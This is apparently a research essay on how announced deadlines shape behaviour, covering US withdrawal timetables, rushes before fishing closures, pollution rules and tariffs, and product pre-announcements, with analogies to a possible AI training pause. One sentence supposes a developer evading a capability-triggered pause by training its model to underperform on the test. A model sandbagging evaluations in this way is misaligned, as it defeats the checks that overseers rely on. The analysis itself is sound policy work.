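It is hard to say whether anyone waited out the Americans in Iraq. Maliki warned in 2009 that al-Qaeda was doing so. Fetzer and colleagues see Iraq as another parallel to Afghanistan, because violence decreased sharply after Iraqi troops took the lead in September 2010. But Miller reports that the American military's count of incidents fell steeply in 2007 and 2008, before any withdrawal agreement, and changed little in 2010 and 2011, so it shows hardly any lull that waiting could explain.

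Obama's policy in Afghanistan was the most open of the three. He announced the extra troops and the date when withdrawal would begin in the same speech, before those troops had arrived. He acknowledged in private that a timetable might encourage the enemy to "run out the clock". But the July 2011 date marked only the beginning of a withdrawal, and General David Petraeus told Congress that its pace would depend on conditions. In theory, this should have made waiting less attractive, since the Taliban couldn't know how long they would have to wait. Critics at the time worried that the Taliban would hear only that the Americans were leaving.

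### Why losing sides set deadlines

Miller concludes that withdrawal deadlines weaken the military effort and do little for public support. He thinks leaders adopt them to lose gracefully, with a decent interval between the departure of their troops and the defeat of their allies.

Leaders tend to name a withdrawal date when a war is already going badly, so the wars Miller cites might have ended in the same way without a timetable. By September 1969, when Nixon had only just begun to bring troops home, most Americans already thought the Vietnam War was a mistake. In the months before Obama's speech of December 2009, the share of Americans who thought the war in Afghanistan was going well fell from 54 to 32 per cent, and American deaths there in 2009 were more than double those in 2008. Miller accepts that defeat may have been unavoidable, but he thinks the timetables almost certainly made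 it worse.

This objection applies less to Iraq, because violence there had fallen a long way when the two governments agreed on the date, and the pressure for it came from Iraqi politics. But in all three wars, much of what went wrong was due to the absence of the troops. Iraqi units lacked supplies and maintenance, and South Vietnamese units lacked air cover, as they would have if the Americans had left without announcing a date. Miller himself says that it may be a mistake to treat timetables as separate from withdrawal. To isolate the effect of a date, he would need a similar war in which an army left without announcing one, or a case in which an army announced a date and then stayed.

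In November 1995, President Bill Clinton told Americans that the peacekeeping mission in Bosnia "should and will take about one year", but American forces stayed for nine years. Miller doesn't examine whether armed groups in Bosnia held back for that first year in the hope of resuming the war, so the case doesn't show whether they tried to wait out the deadline. It does show why an audience might discount a withdrawal date, particularly one that a president offers to reassure voters at home.

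### From Doha to the fall of Kabul

Afghans heard many dates over the years, and some of them held.

| Announced | What American leaders or their partners said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Troops will start to leave in July 2011 | They did |
| July 2010 | Afghan forces will lead everywhere by 2014 | The handover finished on time |
| May 2014 | All American troops will leave by the end of 2016 | Obama dropped the plan in late 2015 |
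| February 2020 | All American troops will leave by May 2021 | President Joe Biden postponed the date |
| April 2021 | All American troops will leave by 11 September 2021 | Biden moved the date to 31 August, and Kabul fell on 15 August |

Obama abandoned his final withdrawal date soon after the Taliban briefly seized the northern city of Kunduz. An Afghan official could reasonably have concluded that the Americans would stay if things got bad enough.

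The promise of February 2020 was part of an agreement that the Trump administration signed with the Taliban in Doha, Qatar. In return, the Taliban accepted conditions that included ending attacks on American and coalition forces, the NZ Herald reports. They had sharply reduced their attacks for a week before the signing. Fetzer and colleagues, who finished their paper in January 2021, noted reports of intelligence that the Taliban meant to break the agreement and overwhelm the Afghan government once the Americans had left. They compared this with what happened after the withdrawals of 1989 and 2014.

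American commanders advised keeping about 2,500 troops. Biden instead decided on a complete withdrawal and moved the deadline to 11 September, according to The Express Tribune. The new date gave the Afghan government four more months than the Doha agreement had, but the decision removed most of the remaining doubt about whether the Americans would leave.

Congress asked the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the US watchdog for spending there, to explain why the Afghan forces collapsed. In an interim report in May 2022, SIGAR named the decision to withdraw troops and contractors as the "single most important factor". It traced that decision to the Doha agreement and then to Biden's announcement, and found that the two had destroyed Afghan soldiers' morale.

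### What Afghan soldiers and officials expected

SIGAR's findings suggest that the withdrawal date in Afghanistan affected the government's side at least as much as the enemy, although debate about such dates usually concerns the enemy. Task & Purpose reports that Afghan soldiers had relied on American forces to prevent heavy losses and on the United States to make their government pay them. After the Doha agreement, many felt abandoned. A senior Afghan officer told SIGAR that soldiers "knew they were not the winner" (WLRN, 2022).

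A soldier's willingness to fight depends partly on whether he thinks others will. In a hypothetical outpost of 100 men, each wants to stay if the outpost will hold and leave if it will fall. Holding it takes 50 men if American aircraft are likely to come and 90 if they are not. If every man expects about 70 to stay, the outpost holds when air support is likely. Without that support they all leave, including those who would have liked to fight. Announcing a withdrawal date can make them leave months before the aircraft do, because each man knows that the others have heard it too. For the same reason, a public date can help people stop an activity together.

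President Ashraf Ghani's inner circle seems to have made the opposite mistake. It dismissed an early warning that the Americans would leave. According to WLRN's account of the report, Afghan leaders realised only four months before the withdrawal that their military had "no logistics and supply capability". They had taken no part in the Doha talks and struggled to understand the deal. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) adds that the government had no national security strategy for after the Americans left, and that Ghani kept replacing commanders with loyalists. Units complained that they were short of ammunition, food and water.

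The same announcement was therefore credible to one audience and much less so to another, and this combination was especially damaging. Soldiers who believed that the Americans would leave lost heart, while leaders who didn't believe it failed to prepare. The leaders' doubts were understandable because so many earlier dates had slipped, just as American officers had some reason to expect an extension in Iraq.

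SIGAR relied partly on interviews with Afghans who had just lost a war and had reason to blame Washington for it. It is also hard to separate the effect of expecting the withdrawal from the effect of the withdrawal itself. Contractors who repaired the army's helicopters left in 2021, so some units had already lost their air support. Responsible Statecraft's *Why the Afghan government collapsed after the US withdrawal* (2022) puts more weight on Washington's having built a dependent army. According to The National Interest's *Inspector General Blames Trump’s Taliban Deal for Afghan Collapse*, SIGAR saw the coming departure as a "catalyst" for problems the Afghan forces already had, including low morale. The two accounts are compatible, since an army that could supply and pay itself would have had less to fear from any withdrawal date.

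General Creighton Abrams, the American commander in Vietnam, had a similar worry about his own soldiers, who had to keep taking risks in a war their government had decided to leave. If a developer announces a pause three months ahead, its engineers might start looking for other jobs straight away, especially if each expects colleagues to do the same.

### What a deadline can buy

Leaders who set withdrawal dates weren't ignorant of the risk that the enemy would wait. They thought that they would get something in return.

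An enemy that waits also gives its opponents time. When Kissinger considered a ceasefire in 1971, he thought it would give the South Vietnamese a year without war to build up. Whether waiting helps the enemy depends on which side uses the time better. In Afghanistan, the government's forces grew from 195,000 in December 2009 to 323,000 two years later, but they still lacked intelligence, air support and a working supply system when the foreign troops left. The same reasoning applies to a rival that postpones a launch until a developer has paused. If the developer spends those months making its systems safe while the rival refines a finished product, the delay may do more good than harm.

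Leaders also hoped a date would put pressure on their allies. Robert Gates, Obama's defence secretary, supported the Afghan timetable because he thought that only something dramatic would make Karzai's government take responsibility for the country's security. There is little sign that it worked. The World Bank's indicators showed no significant progress after 2009 on political stability or the rule of law, and barely any on corruption. Critics had predicted that Afghan officials unsure of the future would look after themselves instead of reforming the state.

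The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Miller quotes, suggests why such pressure often fails. An ally has a reason to improve if it believes that its protector will stay if it does and leave if it doesn't. If a fixed date means the troops will leave in 2014 whatever the ally does, reforming can't keep them there, though the ally does have a reason to prepare for their absence.

The third hope was that voters would tolerate a war for longer if they could see an end to it. Polls don't show wars becoming more popular after leaders announced withdrawals. The share of Americans who called the Vietnam War a mistake was 58 per cent in September 1969 and 60 per cent when the Paris peace agreement was signed in January 1973. For the war in Afghanistan, it rose from 36 per cent in November 2009 to 49 per cent in February 2014. But support might have fallen faster without a date, and popularity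 may be the wrong test. Gates argued that Obama's deadlines gave the mission five more years. Deadlines could do that by helping a president keep his own party's votes in Congress, even if the war became no more popular with the public.

In late 2011, 75 per cent of Americans and 96 per cent of Democrats backed Obama's withdrawal from Iraq. Support for a timetable for Afghanistan also rose after he announced one, from 47 per cent in February 2009 to 66 per cent in July 2010. He seems to have created some of the public demand that he said he was meeting. That demand makes a date harder to abandon, which helps to convince an ally that the date is real but is a problem if the war gets worse.

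The clearest benefit of a withdrawal deadline is that it can be traded for concessions. Iraq's vice-president, Tariq al-Hashimi, told the Americans in May 2008 that no security agreement could win support in Iraq without a timeline for withdrawal. The United Nations mandate for the American presence was running out, so by accepting a date the Americans gained a legal basis to stay for three more years. At Doha, the Americans agreed to a date in exchange for the Taliban's promise not to attack them.

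Nixon argued in 1971 that announcing a departure from Vietnam "regardless of what the enemy does" would throw away his best means of getting American prisoners back. Similarly, an AI developer that is willing to pause could offer rivals a pause date in exchange for a pause of their own or access to their safety research. Once it has published the date without conditions, they have no reason to give anything for it.

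## Announced restrictions on fishing, pollution and trade

Unlike a military withdrawal date, which gives an army's opponents a reason to wait, a government's announcement of a ban, a stricter standard or a new tax gives the people it will bind a reason to act before it takes effect. Researchers have found large rushes before some of these restrictions began and none before others.

### Fishing the Phoenix Islands before they closed

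The Phoenix Islands Protected Area is a stretch of the central Pacific about the size of California. It belongs to the island nation of Kiribati, which for years banned fishing in only a small part of it. On 1 January 2015 Kiribati closed the whole area to commercial fishing, and fishing there fell almost to zero.

McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *The blue paradox*, studied how fishing crews behaved once they could anticipate the closure. They used data from Global Fishing Watch, which tracks vessels by satellite and uses algorithms to identify when each is fishing. They calculated the daily hours of fishing per 1,000 square kilometres from 2012 to 2016.

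The comparison area was the waters around Kiribati's other two island chains, the Line and Gilbert Islands, 500 to 1,000 kilometres away. Boats there fish under the same government and catch mostly the same kinds of tuna. Until August 2013, fishing in the two areas followed almost the same trend.

The researchers couldn't observe when captains began to expect the closure, so they used 1 September 2013, the date of the earliest mention of a possible full closure that they could find through Google. Between then and the closure, fishing in the future reserve rose by 130 per cent relative to the comparison waters, where fishing hardly changed. The extra fishing equalled all the fishing that the ban prevented in its first year and a half, so the ban produced a net reduction in hours fished only from about the middle of 2016.

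Economists wouldn't necessarily expect fishing to increase before a ban. Where anyone may fish, boats should keep arriving until there is no profit left, so a coming ban gives nobody a reason to send more. McDermott and colleagues suggest that the Phoenix Islands weren't really open to all. Kiribati sold a limited number of fishing days to some types of boat, and fleets that knew the waters well had an advantage over newcomers. Each fleet increased its fishing roughly in proportion to its earlier share, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

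The study has no direct data on fish numbers. If tuna had gathered around the Phoenix Islands in 2014, boats would have followed them even without the ban. The result held after adjusting for sea temperature, which affects fish stocks and the cost of fishing, but temperature is only a rough guide to where the tuna were. Some of the extra boats may also have come from other countries' waters, in which case the Pacific as a whole lost fewer fish than the reserve did. But the damage to the reserve could have lasted longer than a year and a half if the rush left too few fish to breed.

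Good fishing can be mistaken for a rush to beat a closure. On 15 September 2016, President Barack Obama created a protected area in the Atlantic off Massachusetts and gave most commercial fishing boats two months to leave. Lynham (2022), in *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening*, found that tuna boats fished there during those two months, although none had done so in the same weeks of 2014 or 2015. They had come because fishing was good that autumn, and boats were just as active in nearby waters that stayed open.

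The fleets that Lynham studied had little to gain by rushing to fish in the protected area before the ban. More than 99 per cent of their fishing before the ban took place outside it, and the main squid and mackerel seasons there hadn't begun. When President Donald Trump reopened the area in June 2020, the boats didn't return in large numbers.

The short notice may also have helped. McDermott said in the University of Oregon's *Plans for marine reserves can spark overfishing, study finds* that governments could leave less time between planning a reserve and enforcing it, but that winning the consent of the people affected takes time. An AI pause that several developers have to agree on would face the same difficulty, because months of negotiation would give them advance warning.

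### Selling coal before a limit on pollution

The name "blue paradox" echoes the "green paradox", an argument by the economist Hans-Werner Sinn about climate policy. Most such policies target people who burn fuel, but Sinn considered how the owners of the fuel would respond.

Suppose a mine owner can sell a tonne of coal for $100 today or $105 next year, and can earn 5 per cent interest on her money, so it makes no difference to her when she sells. The government then announces a tax of $20 a tonne from next year, and she expects to bear all of it. Waiting would now leave her with $85, which is worth about $81 today, so she sells at once. When other owners do the same, coal becomes cheaper and power stations burn more of it. Pollution therefore rises, at least until the tax begins, although the tax was meant to reduce it.

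Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, tested this argument on the American Acid Rain Program. President George H. W. Bush signed the programme into law in November 1990. It capped emissions of sulphur dioxide, which comes from the sulphur in coal, and from January 1995 it applied to 263 generating units with high emissions. Mine owners therefore had just over four years to sell high-sulphur coal before the cap made it harder to sell.

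If Sinn was right, coal should have become cheaper during those years, and the affected power stations should have burned more of it, especially the dirtiest kinds. The researchers used data from 1986 to 1994 to compare these stations with others in the same states. Earlier laws already regulated those other stations, and the new cap wouldn't apply to them until 2000.

On the spot market, where buyers pay the current price instead of one fixed by a long contract, coal cost about 9 per cent less in 1990–92 than in the three years before. The discount for high-sulphur coal also grew by about 40 per cent. However, this part of the study has no comparison group, and the timing doesn't fit perfectly. After adjustments for quality and transport, prices were lowest in 1990, and most of that year came before Bush signed the law, although he had proposed it in 1989. By 1994, when owners should still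 have been hurrying to sell, prices had risen above their 1989 level. Di Maria and colleagues suggest that a long miners' strike in 1993 caused the recovery.

The affected power stations as a whole didn't burn detectably more coal, but those that bought over 40 per cent of their coal on the spot market increased their purchases by about 14 to 17 per cent compared with other affected stations. The affected stations didn't switch to dirtier coal. From 1991 they bought cleaner coal on the spot market, so they seem to have been preparing for the cap.

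Mine owners may have wanted to sell more coal before the cap took effect, but they needed power stations to burn it. Most stations bought coal under contracts that lasted about ten years on average, so they couldn't easily take advantage of a lower spot price. Many large stations already ran close to full capacity day and night, and expanding one for four years of cheap coal would have made little sense. Some states also required stations to submit compliance plans in advance, and those stations reduced the sulphur in their coal by more than others did.

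Di Maria and colleagues don't find this reassuring about climate policy. If only some countries limit their emissions, growing economies elsewhere can buy the fuel that owners are keen to sell, and they can increase their fuel use more than ageing American power stations could.

### Buying trucks before they became cleaner

A freight company can avoid a new emissions standard by ordering its next truck early. In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set much stricter emissions limits for new truck engines, starting with the 2007 model year. The agency expected the change to add $3,230 to the price of a heavy truck and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. The industry predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000, and some analysts advised companies to buy before the standard took effect.

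Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, used monthly sales from 1991 to 2015 to look for a rush to buy the heaviest trucks before a new US emissions standard took effect. They couldn't find a suitable comparison group, because Canada adopted the same standard at the same time, Mexico followed a year later, and car sales respond differently to oil prices and the economy. They instead predicted truck sales from oil prices, economic output, the season and the year, and checked when actual sales departed from the prediction.

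Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins treat July 2007 as the start of the standard. In the seven months before then, companies bought about 4,450 more trucks a month than predicted, nearly a third of an average month's sales. In the seven months afterwards, they bought about 5,200 fewer. The rush therefore changed when companies bought trucks but probably not how many they bought in the end. It still did harm, because a truck bought early keeps its dirtier engine for life. In the published version of the study, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018) estimate that companies bought 31,164 trucks early and that these caused up to $118 million of environmental damage.

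These figures are uncertain. The estimated rush is about 2,250 trucks a month if the researchers use five months on either side of the date, and about 7,400 if they use six. The difference is partly due to sharp movements in oil prices at the time. NADA, an American dealers' association, cites a much larger estimate of 104,077 extra trucks in 2005 and 2006. The model that Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins used gives each calendar year its own average, so it would largely miss a rush that lasted all of 2006. But the larger estimate is accompanied by an estimated fall of 149,272 trucks in 2007 and 2008, and the slowing economy must explain some of that fall.

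Others deny that there was a rush. The consultancy ERM compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks and found no significant effect on sales before the standards of 2004, 2007, 2010 or 2014, according to NRDC's *Setting the Record Straight on Clean Truck Standards*. NRDC was one of three environmental groups that commissioned the study, and an industry analyst dismissed it as nonsense in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says ‘No Evidence’ of Truck Prebuys* (2022).

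Dealers have an interest in showing that standards disrupt sales, and environmental groups in showing that they don't. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found a rush even though they worked for an environmental group. They also considered and rejected the comparison with cars that ERM used. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that American and Canadian production of heavy trucks rose by 20 to 23 per cent in the six months before an earlier diesel standard. A rush before 2007 is therefore likely, though nobody has measured its size well.

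Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins recommend introducing a standard in stages, or giving credits to companies that comply early. Either would avoid the sudden jump in costs that encourages companies to act just before a standard takes effect.

### Importing before tariffs, and buying before a subsidy ends

On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced tariffs on goods from almost every country, after months of threatening them. American companies had already been stocking up. Imports of goods and services in the first quarter were 23.3 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, March 2025* (2025).

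The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025) reported that goods imports rose to $346.8 billion in March and then fell to $277.9 billion in April. Its figures show which goods' imports changed most in March, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Deficit Plummets as Tariffs Hit Imports* shows the same for April.

| Change in imports from the previous month | March 2025 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All goods | up $17.8 billion | down $68.9 billion |
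| Medicines | up $20.9 billion | down $26.0 billion |
| Finished metal shapes, including gold bars | down $10.3 billion | down $16.9 billion |
| Passenger cars | up $2.1 billion | down $6.4 billion |

The medicines are especially informative because Trump had only threatened to tax them, and the tariffs announced in April exempted most of them. Drug companies shipped medicines early to get ahead of the threat, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported, and imports from Ireland, where many of the companies have factories, doubled in a month. A tariff in force can't explain the fall in April, which probably happened because companies had already shipped so much.

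The tariff threats at first increased imports, which the government wanted to reduce. Trade took nearly five percentage points off annualised growth in the first quarter, the most on record, and the economy shrank, according to Transport Topics' *Trade Deficit Widens to Record on Pre-Tariffs Import Surge*.

The March rush did not extend to imports from China, which were only $29.4 billion, the lowest for five years, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *March 2025 Press Highlights* (2025). New tariffs on Chinese goods had begun in February and risen in early March, so it was too late to avoid them. By May, imports from China had fallen to $20.5 billion, while those from Vietnam had reached a record $16.0 billion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *May 2025 Press Highlights* (2025). Trump had suspended the highest rates on Vietnamese goods until July, which gave buyers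 a reason to hurry. But they may also have wanted a permanent replacement for Chinese suppliers, and the monthly totals don't distinguish between the two motives.

These figures have no good comparison group because the tariffs threatened nearly every country and product, but the previous year gives some idea of normal imports. Haver Analytics reported that goods imports in April were still 2.5 per cent higher than a year earlier. If companies had only moved their purchases forward, imports should later have fallen below normal. Imports had not yet fallen that far in April, perhaps because some companies were still stocking up before the suspended rates returned.

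The end of a subsidy gives buyers the same reason to hurry as the start of a tax. A law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025 ended a federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for new electric cars after 30 September. Sales reached a record in the third quarter and fell steeply in the fourth. Buyers could qualify by signing a binding contract and making a first payment by the deadline, even if the car arrived later, so a shortage of cars at dealers was less of an obstacle than it might have been. Manufacturers were also offering discounts, so the deadline may not account for the whole rise.

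### Deadlines that kept moving

The highest of the April tariffs were due to take effect on 9 April. Trump suspended them that day for 90 days, later moved the new date from 9 July to 1 August, and brought in revised rates on 7 August. An April 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business by 19 January 2025 or face a ban. TikTok shut down in the United States for less than a day, and Trump then postponed enforcement five times that year. A new joint venture took over the American business in January 2026.

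People who see a deadline move several times might reasonably stop reacting to it, and there is some sign of this. Many American TikTok users joined RedNote, another Chinese app, just before the first deadline, but no move of similar size seems to have come before the later ones. Imports rose again in July 2025, shortly before the new tariffs took effect, but stayed well below their March level.

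Neither case shows that people had stopped believing the dates. TikTok users who wanted a second app already had one by February. An importer that filled its warehouse in March couldn't fill it again in July, even if it was sure the tariffs were coming. Some tariffs had also begun by then, so waiting cost less than it had in the spring. A better test would follow companies that had the space and money to stock up before every date, but no such test exists for either case.

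Postponing a restriction can increase the total amount of rushing, because people have more time to act before it starts. A mine owner who has sold all the coal she can by January will sell more in February if a coal tax is postponed to March. In the Phoenix Islands, a year's delay would have given boats another year to fish.

If people stop believing a date, they will rush less before it, but they will also be less prepared when it finally holds. After several American withdrawal dates had slipped, Afghan leaders did not believe the final one and were unprepared for it. If an AI developer postponed its own pause twice, its rivals might stop hurrying to beat the date, but they might also have no plans to pause alongside it.

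### What makes a large rush likely

These cases differ in too many ways for any single comparison to isolate one cause. Together they suggest that people rush most when they can increase their activity, keep what they gain, get enough notice and believe the restriction is coming.

| Restriction | Could people keep the gain? | Could they do more beforehand? | Notice | Rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix Islands closure | Yes, by selling the fish | Yes | 16 months | Large |
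| Atlantic closure | Yes, but there was little to gain | Only some fleets were in season | 2 months | None found |
| Acid Rain Program | Yes, by burning cheap coal | Rarely | 4 years | Only at flexible power stations |
| 2007 truck standard | Yes, for the life of the truck | Yes | 6 years | Probably large |
| Threatened tariff on medicines | Yes, in a warehouse | Yes | Months, with no fixed date | Large |

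The gain from acting before a deadline lasts when the rule exempts what people have already done. Truck companies rushed to buy because the standard applied only to new trucks. If the standard had covered older trucks from the same day, buying early would have gained them nothing. A pause in AI training would similarly let developers keep any model they had finished before it began, and that model would go on earning money throughout the pause. A government could weaken the motive to rush by announcing that the rule would also cover any model whose training began after the announcement. This would work only if developers believed that the government would enforce the rule against models already in use.

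Spare capacity seems to have mattered more than notice for coal, since four years' notice didn't let a power station already running at full output produce more. Frontier developers are in a similar position if all their chips are busy. But they also use chips to serve customers, and before a pause they could move some of these to training, accept slower service for a few weeks, and move them back once the pause began.

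Longer notice lets people expand their capacity and spread the extra work over more months. They don't need it when they can act quickly, as the drug companies did, and it can be useless when the extra time is still too short to build anything. Longer notice also gives people time to prepare, as the power stations did when they tried cleaner coal. Shorter notice of an AI pause would therefore limit the rush but leave less time to arrange inspections or find other work for affected staff.

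Belief is the hardest of the four to assess, because none of these studies asked people how likely they thought the restriction was. Even a fairly weak expectation can be enough to make people rush when they lose little by acting early. Drug companies moved billions of dollars of medicines because of a threatened tariff, and McDermott and colleagues note that gun sales surged after the Sandy Hook school shooting of 2012 led to calls for stricter gun laws. A company that imports medicine early pays for storage, but it can still sell the medicine if the tariff never comes. Similarly, a developer that trains a model early keeps the model if nobody pauses, so it may rush even if it only weakly expects a pause.

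A restriction triggered by a condition instead of a date can still give people a motive to act before it applies. American law protects the habitat of the red-cockaded woodpecker, so landowners face restrictions once the birds settle on their property. McDermott and colleagues describe how landowners in North Carolina and elsewhere had an incentive to cut down their trees before any woodpeckers arrived, so that the restrictions would never apply. An AI developer that must pause once a test finds a dangerous capability could similarly avoid the pause by training its model to perform badly on that test.

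## Announced release dates for products and AI models

When a company announces a product, customers may wait for it instead of buying from a rival, and the rival may respond before the launch, even though the announcement doesn't restrict anyone.

### How an early announcement holds customers back

Customers wait for a better product if they expect to gain more from it than they lose by waiting. Their choices affect each other more when the product has a network effect, meaning that it becomes more useful as more people use it, as a messaging service does. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed that in such a market, announcing a new product early can determine whether it replaces an incompatible older one.

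In an invented example, four firms each choose a coding tool, one a month from January to April. The old tool is worth 10 to a firm, plus 1 for every other firm that already uses it. A new, incompatible tool will arrive in March, worth 11.5 plus 1 for every other firm that already uses it. If its maker doesn't announce it in advance, the January and February firms buy the old tool. By March the old tool is worth 12 to the third firm and the new one only 11.5, so that firm also buys the old tool, as does the fourth.

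Now suppose the maker announces, just after the first firm buys, that the new tool will arrive in March. The February firm can buy the old tool immediately, which is worth 11 to it, or wait for the new one, which is worth 11.5. If a month's delay lowers the new tool's value by 0.2, the firm waits and buys it in March. The last two firms then also buy the new tool, because it is better and has as many users as the old one.

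The announcement was true and the firm that waited was right to do so, but the January firm is left with a tool that nobody else uses. Once all four firms have bought, their total benefit is 50.3, compared with 52 if they had all used the old tool. If the new tool were worth 13 before counting other users, the same announcement would instead raise the total from 50 to 54.8. Farrell and Saloner likewise concluded that such tactics can leave people better or worse off overall.

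The effect is probably weaker for chatbots. Monthly subscribers can switch as soon as a better model appears, so they have little reason to wait for it. A bank about to spend a year building its software around one developer's model has much more reason to wait.

### Why software is late

Software often arrives so late that the trade calls it vaporware. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) studied 123 software products announced between 1985 and 1995. *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War* (Dranove and Gandal, 2003) reports their finding that only about half shipped within three months of being announced, and that more than a fifth took over nine months. Other summaries of the study say that 47 per cent were more than three months late. The summaries differ on whether the delay is counted from the announcement or from the promised release date. A product announced in January for August, and delivered in August,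 would be slow by the first measure but on time by the second.

Programmers find it hard to predict how long their work will take, so much of this lateness was probably unintentional. But companies can also gain from naming a date they know they'll miss. *Vaporware* (Levy, 1996) models two firms that compete on price, one of which is working on an upgrade. Customers don't know whether the upgrade will arrive in period 3, 4 or 5. They want to belong to that firm's network when the upgrade arrives, so they all buy its existing product one period beforehand. In that period, the firm can charge $1+\beta$ above its costs, where 1 is the value to a customer of sharing a network with everyone else for one period and $\beta$ is the weight the customer gives to the next period. In earlier periods, competition leaves the firm no profit.

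A firm that won't be ready until period 5 would therefore like customers to expect the upgrade in period 3. If it announces period 3, customers will find out in that period that it lied and will doubt its next date. Levy compares successful vaporware to a firm "cashing in on its reputation", because the lie works only if customers trust the firm.

*Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005) examines when a firm would protect its reputation instead of making false announcements. A firm that will make only one announcement has every reason to claim that a good product is coming, so customers should ignore it. If the firm will launch a second product later, customers will judge the firm by its first. Suppose they think a firm is equally likely to be strong, with an 80 per cent chance of making a good product, or weak, with a 20 per cent chance. They initially see a 50 per cent chance that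 its product will be good. Without announcements, a good first product raises that chance to 68 per cent for the second, and a poor one lowers it to 32 per cent.

In the model, strong firms care more than weak ones about being believed when they announce a second product, because that product is more likely to be good and they will earn more from each customer who waits for it. They therefore admit when their first product is poor, while weak firms lie about theirs. Customers can't tell the two kinds of firm apart beforehand, so they discount what firms promise but still learn something from it.

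Choi and colleagues conclude that announcements always benefit customers, even when some are false, but in Farrell and Saloner's model true announcements can do harm. The results differ because Choi and colleagues leave out network effects, so in their model no customer loses when others choose the new product.

Critics accused first IBM and later Microsoft of announcing products early to win market power. Economists who defended IBM argued in 1983 that a firm that broke its promises would soon lose sales. In 1995 the US Justice Department said that an announcement breaks competition law only if the firm knows it is false and the announcement helps the firm gain, keep or use market power. Under that standard, a developer that sincerely announces a model for June and ships it in October has not broken competition law, even if its rivals lost customers in the meantime.

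A company may also announce a product to influence its rivals. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* examines an established firm that falsely announces a product to deter others from developing the same one. But Gerlach (2004) found that a newcomer may keep its product secret, because an announcement could prompt the established firm to cut prices and win over customers before the launch. AI developers have the same reason not to reveal a model until customers can use it.

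### The DVD player and the format that arrived a year late

American shops began selling DVD players in the spring of 1997. On 8 September that year Circuit City, the country's leading electronics chain, announced a competing format called DIVX, without giving a firm launch date. Customers would pay $4 to $5 for a disc that played for 48 hours, and pay again each time they rewatched it after that. Only DIVX machines could play these discs, and they would play ordinary DVDs too. Several big film studios had promised to release films on DIVX, so anyone about to buy a DVD player had reason to wait.

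Dranove and Gandal used monthly figures for DVD players shipped to shops from April 1997 to June 2000. After allowing for price, season and the films available, they estimate that the announcement cut sales by about 20 per cent from September to December 1997. Weekly sales fell through the last quarter of 1997 but rose steeply in the same quarter of 1998 until just before Christmas.

The estimate is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it is not statistically significant by the usual standard. It also depends on a single announcement and four months of sales. DVD sales had already been sluggish that summer. If rumours about DIVX were the cause, the 20 per cent is probably too low, but if the cause was unrelated, it is too high.

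In January 1998 Circuit City's chief executive showed a prototype to the press and said that DIVX would go on sale nationwide in the autumn. Talk of a format war then seemed to die down. This may be because people now knew that DIVX was a long way off, but they also learned that Zenith, a struggling manufacturer with a poor reputation for quality, would make all of that year's players. DIVX went on sale in September, and Circuit City abandoned it in June 1999. By then, people had bought at most 165,000 DIVX players, while shops had received at least 1.9 million DVD players. The withdrawal had no visible effect on DVD sales, probably because people had expected DIVX to be withdrawn for weeks.

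If the vague announcement did hold buyers back, an AI developer might delay its rivals' sales more by promising a better model "soon" than by naming a month. Customers told to expect the model in nine months can buy something else for now.

### What investors reward

Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha (2007) studied how share prices moved after companies announced new software and hardware in advance. They measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's gain or loss that general market movements don't explain. In the short term, abnormal returns were positive only for companies that gave specific information about the product. In the long term, they were positive for companies that kept investors up to date on the product's progress. Both gains were larger for companies with a record of reliability.

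*Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals* (Prasad Mishra and Bhabra, 2001) found that share prices rose after announcements that contained evidence and would be hard to reverse, while investors ignored those that a company could easily take back. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 companies that admitted they would launch a product late and found that the admission cut their market value by 5.25 per cent on average.

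These results suggest that investors distinguish between credible and doubtful release dates. However, companies that give details and deliver on time may also be better run, so a company with a poor record might not gain as much by adding details to its next announcement. Share prices also reflect what investors expected the product to earn, which could be a lot even if no rival changed its plans because of the announcement.

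### Airlines that cut fares before a rival arrived

The best measurements of how companies act before a competitor arrives come from American airlines. When Southwest, a low-cost airline, starts serving a new airport, it often doesn't immediately fly from there to every other airport it serves. In October 2006, for example, it began flying from Washington Dulles, but not to Cleveland, where it already operated. The airlines on that route could guess that it would soon join them. *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2008) found that Southwest had about an 18.5 per cent chance per quarter of entering a route when it already served both airports, compared with about 0.25 per cent when it served only one.

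They studied 704 threatened routes between 1993 and 2004, using a 10 per cent sample of all domestic tickets. By the time Southwest was operating at both airports on a route, the big airlines' fares there were 17 per cent lower than two to three years before. After Southwest had been flying the route for some time, the big airlines' fares were 29 per cent below that earlier level, so more than half of the eventual fall came before Southwest flew the route.

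The fall in fares was still 15 per cent after Goolsbee and Syverson allowed for the same airlines' fares on other routes from these airports, which suggests it didn't happen just because the airports had become cheaper to use. Airlines also didn't cut fares to a nearby airport in the same city that Southwest didn't serve. The cuts started around nine months before Southwest opened at the second airport. Southwest usually announced its arrival about six months ahead, but people in the industry could have heard earlier because it had to negotiate for gates.

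On another 223 routes, Southwest started flying as soon as it opened at the second airport. It had announced these routes beforehand, so its rivals knew when it would arrive and had almost no chance of stopping it. The table compares fares with their level two to three years before Southwest opened at the second airport.

| When | Southwest might enter the route | Southwest had announced the route |
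|---|---|---|
| Nine months before it opened at the second airport | 13% lower | 6% lower, not statistically significant |
| Three months before | 13% lower | 6% lower, not statistically significant |
| Nine months or more after it began flying the route | 29% lower | 32% lower |

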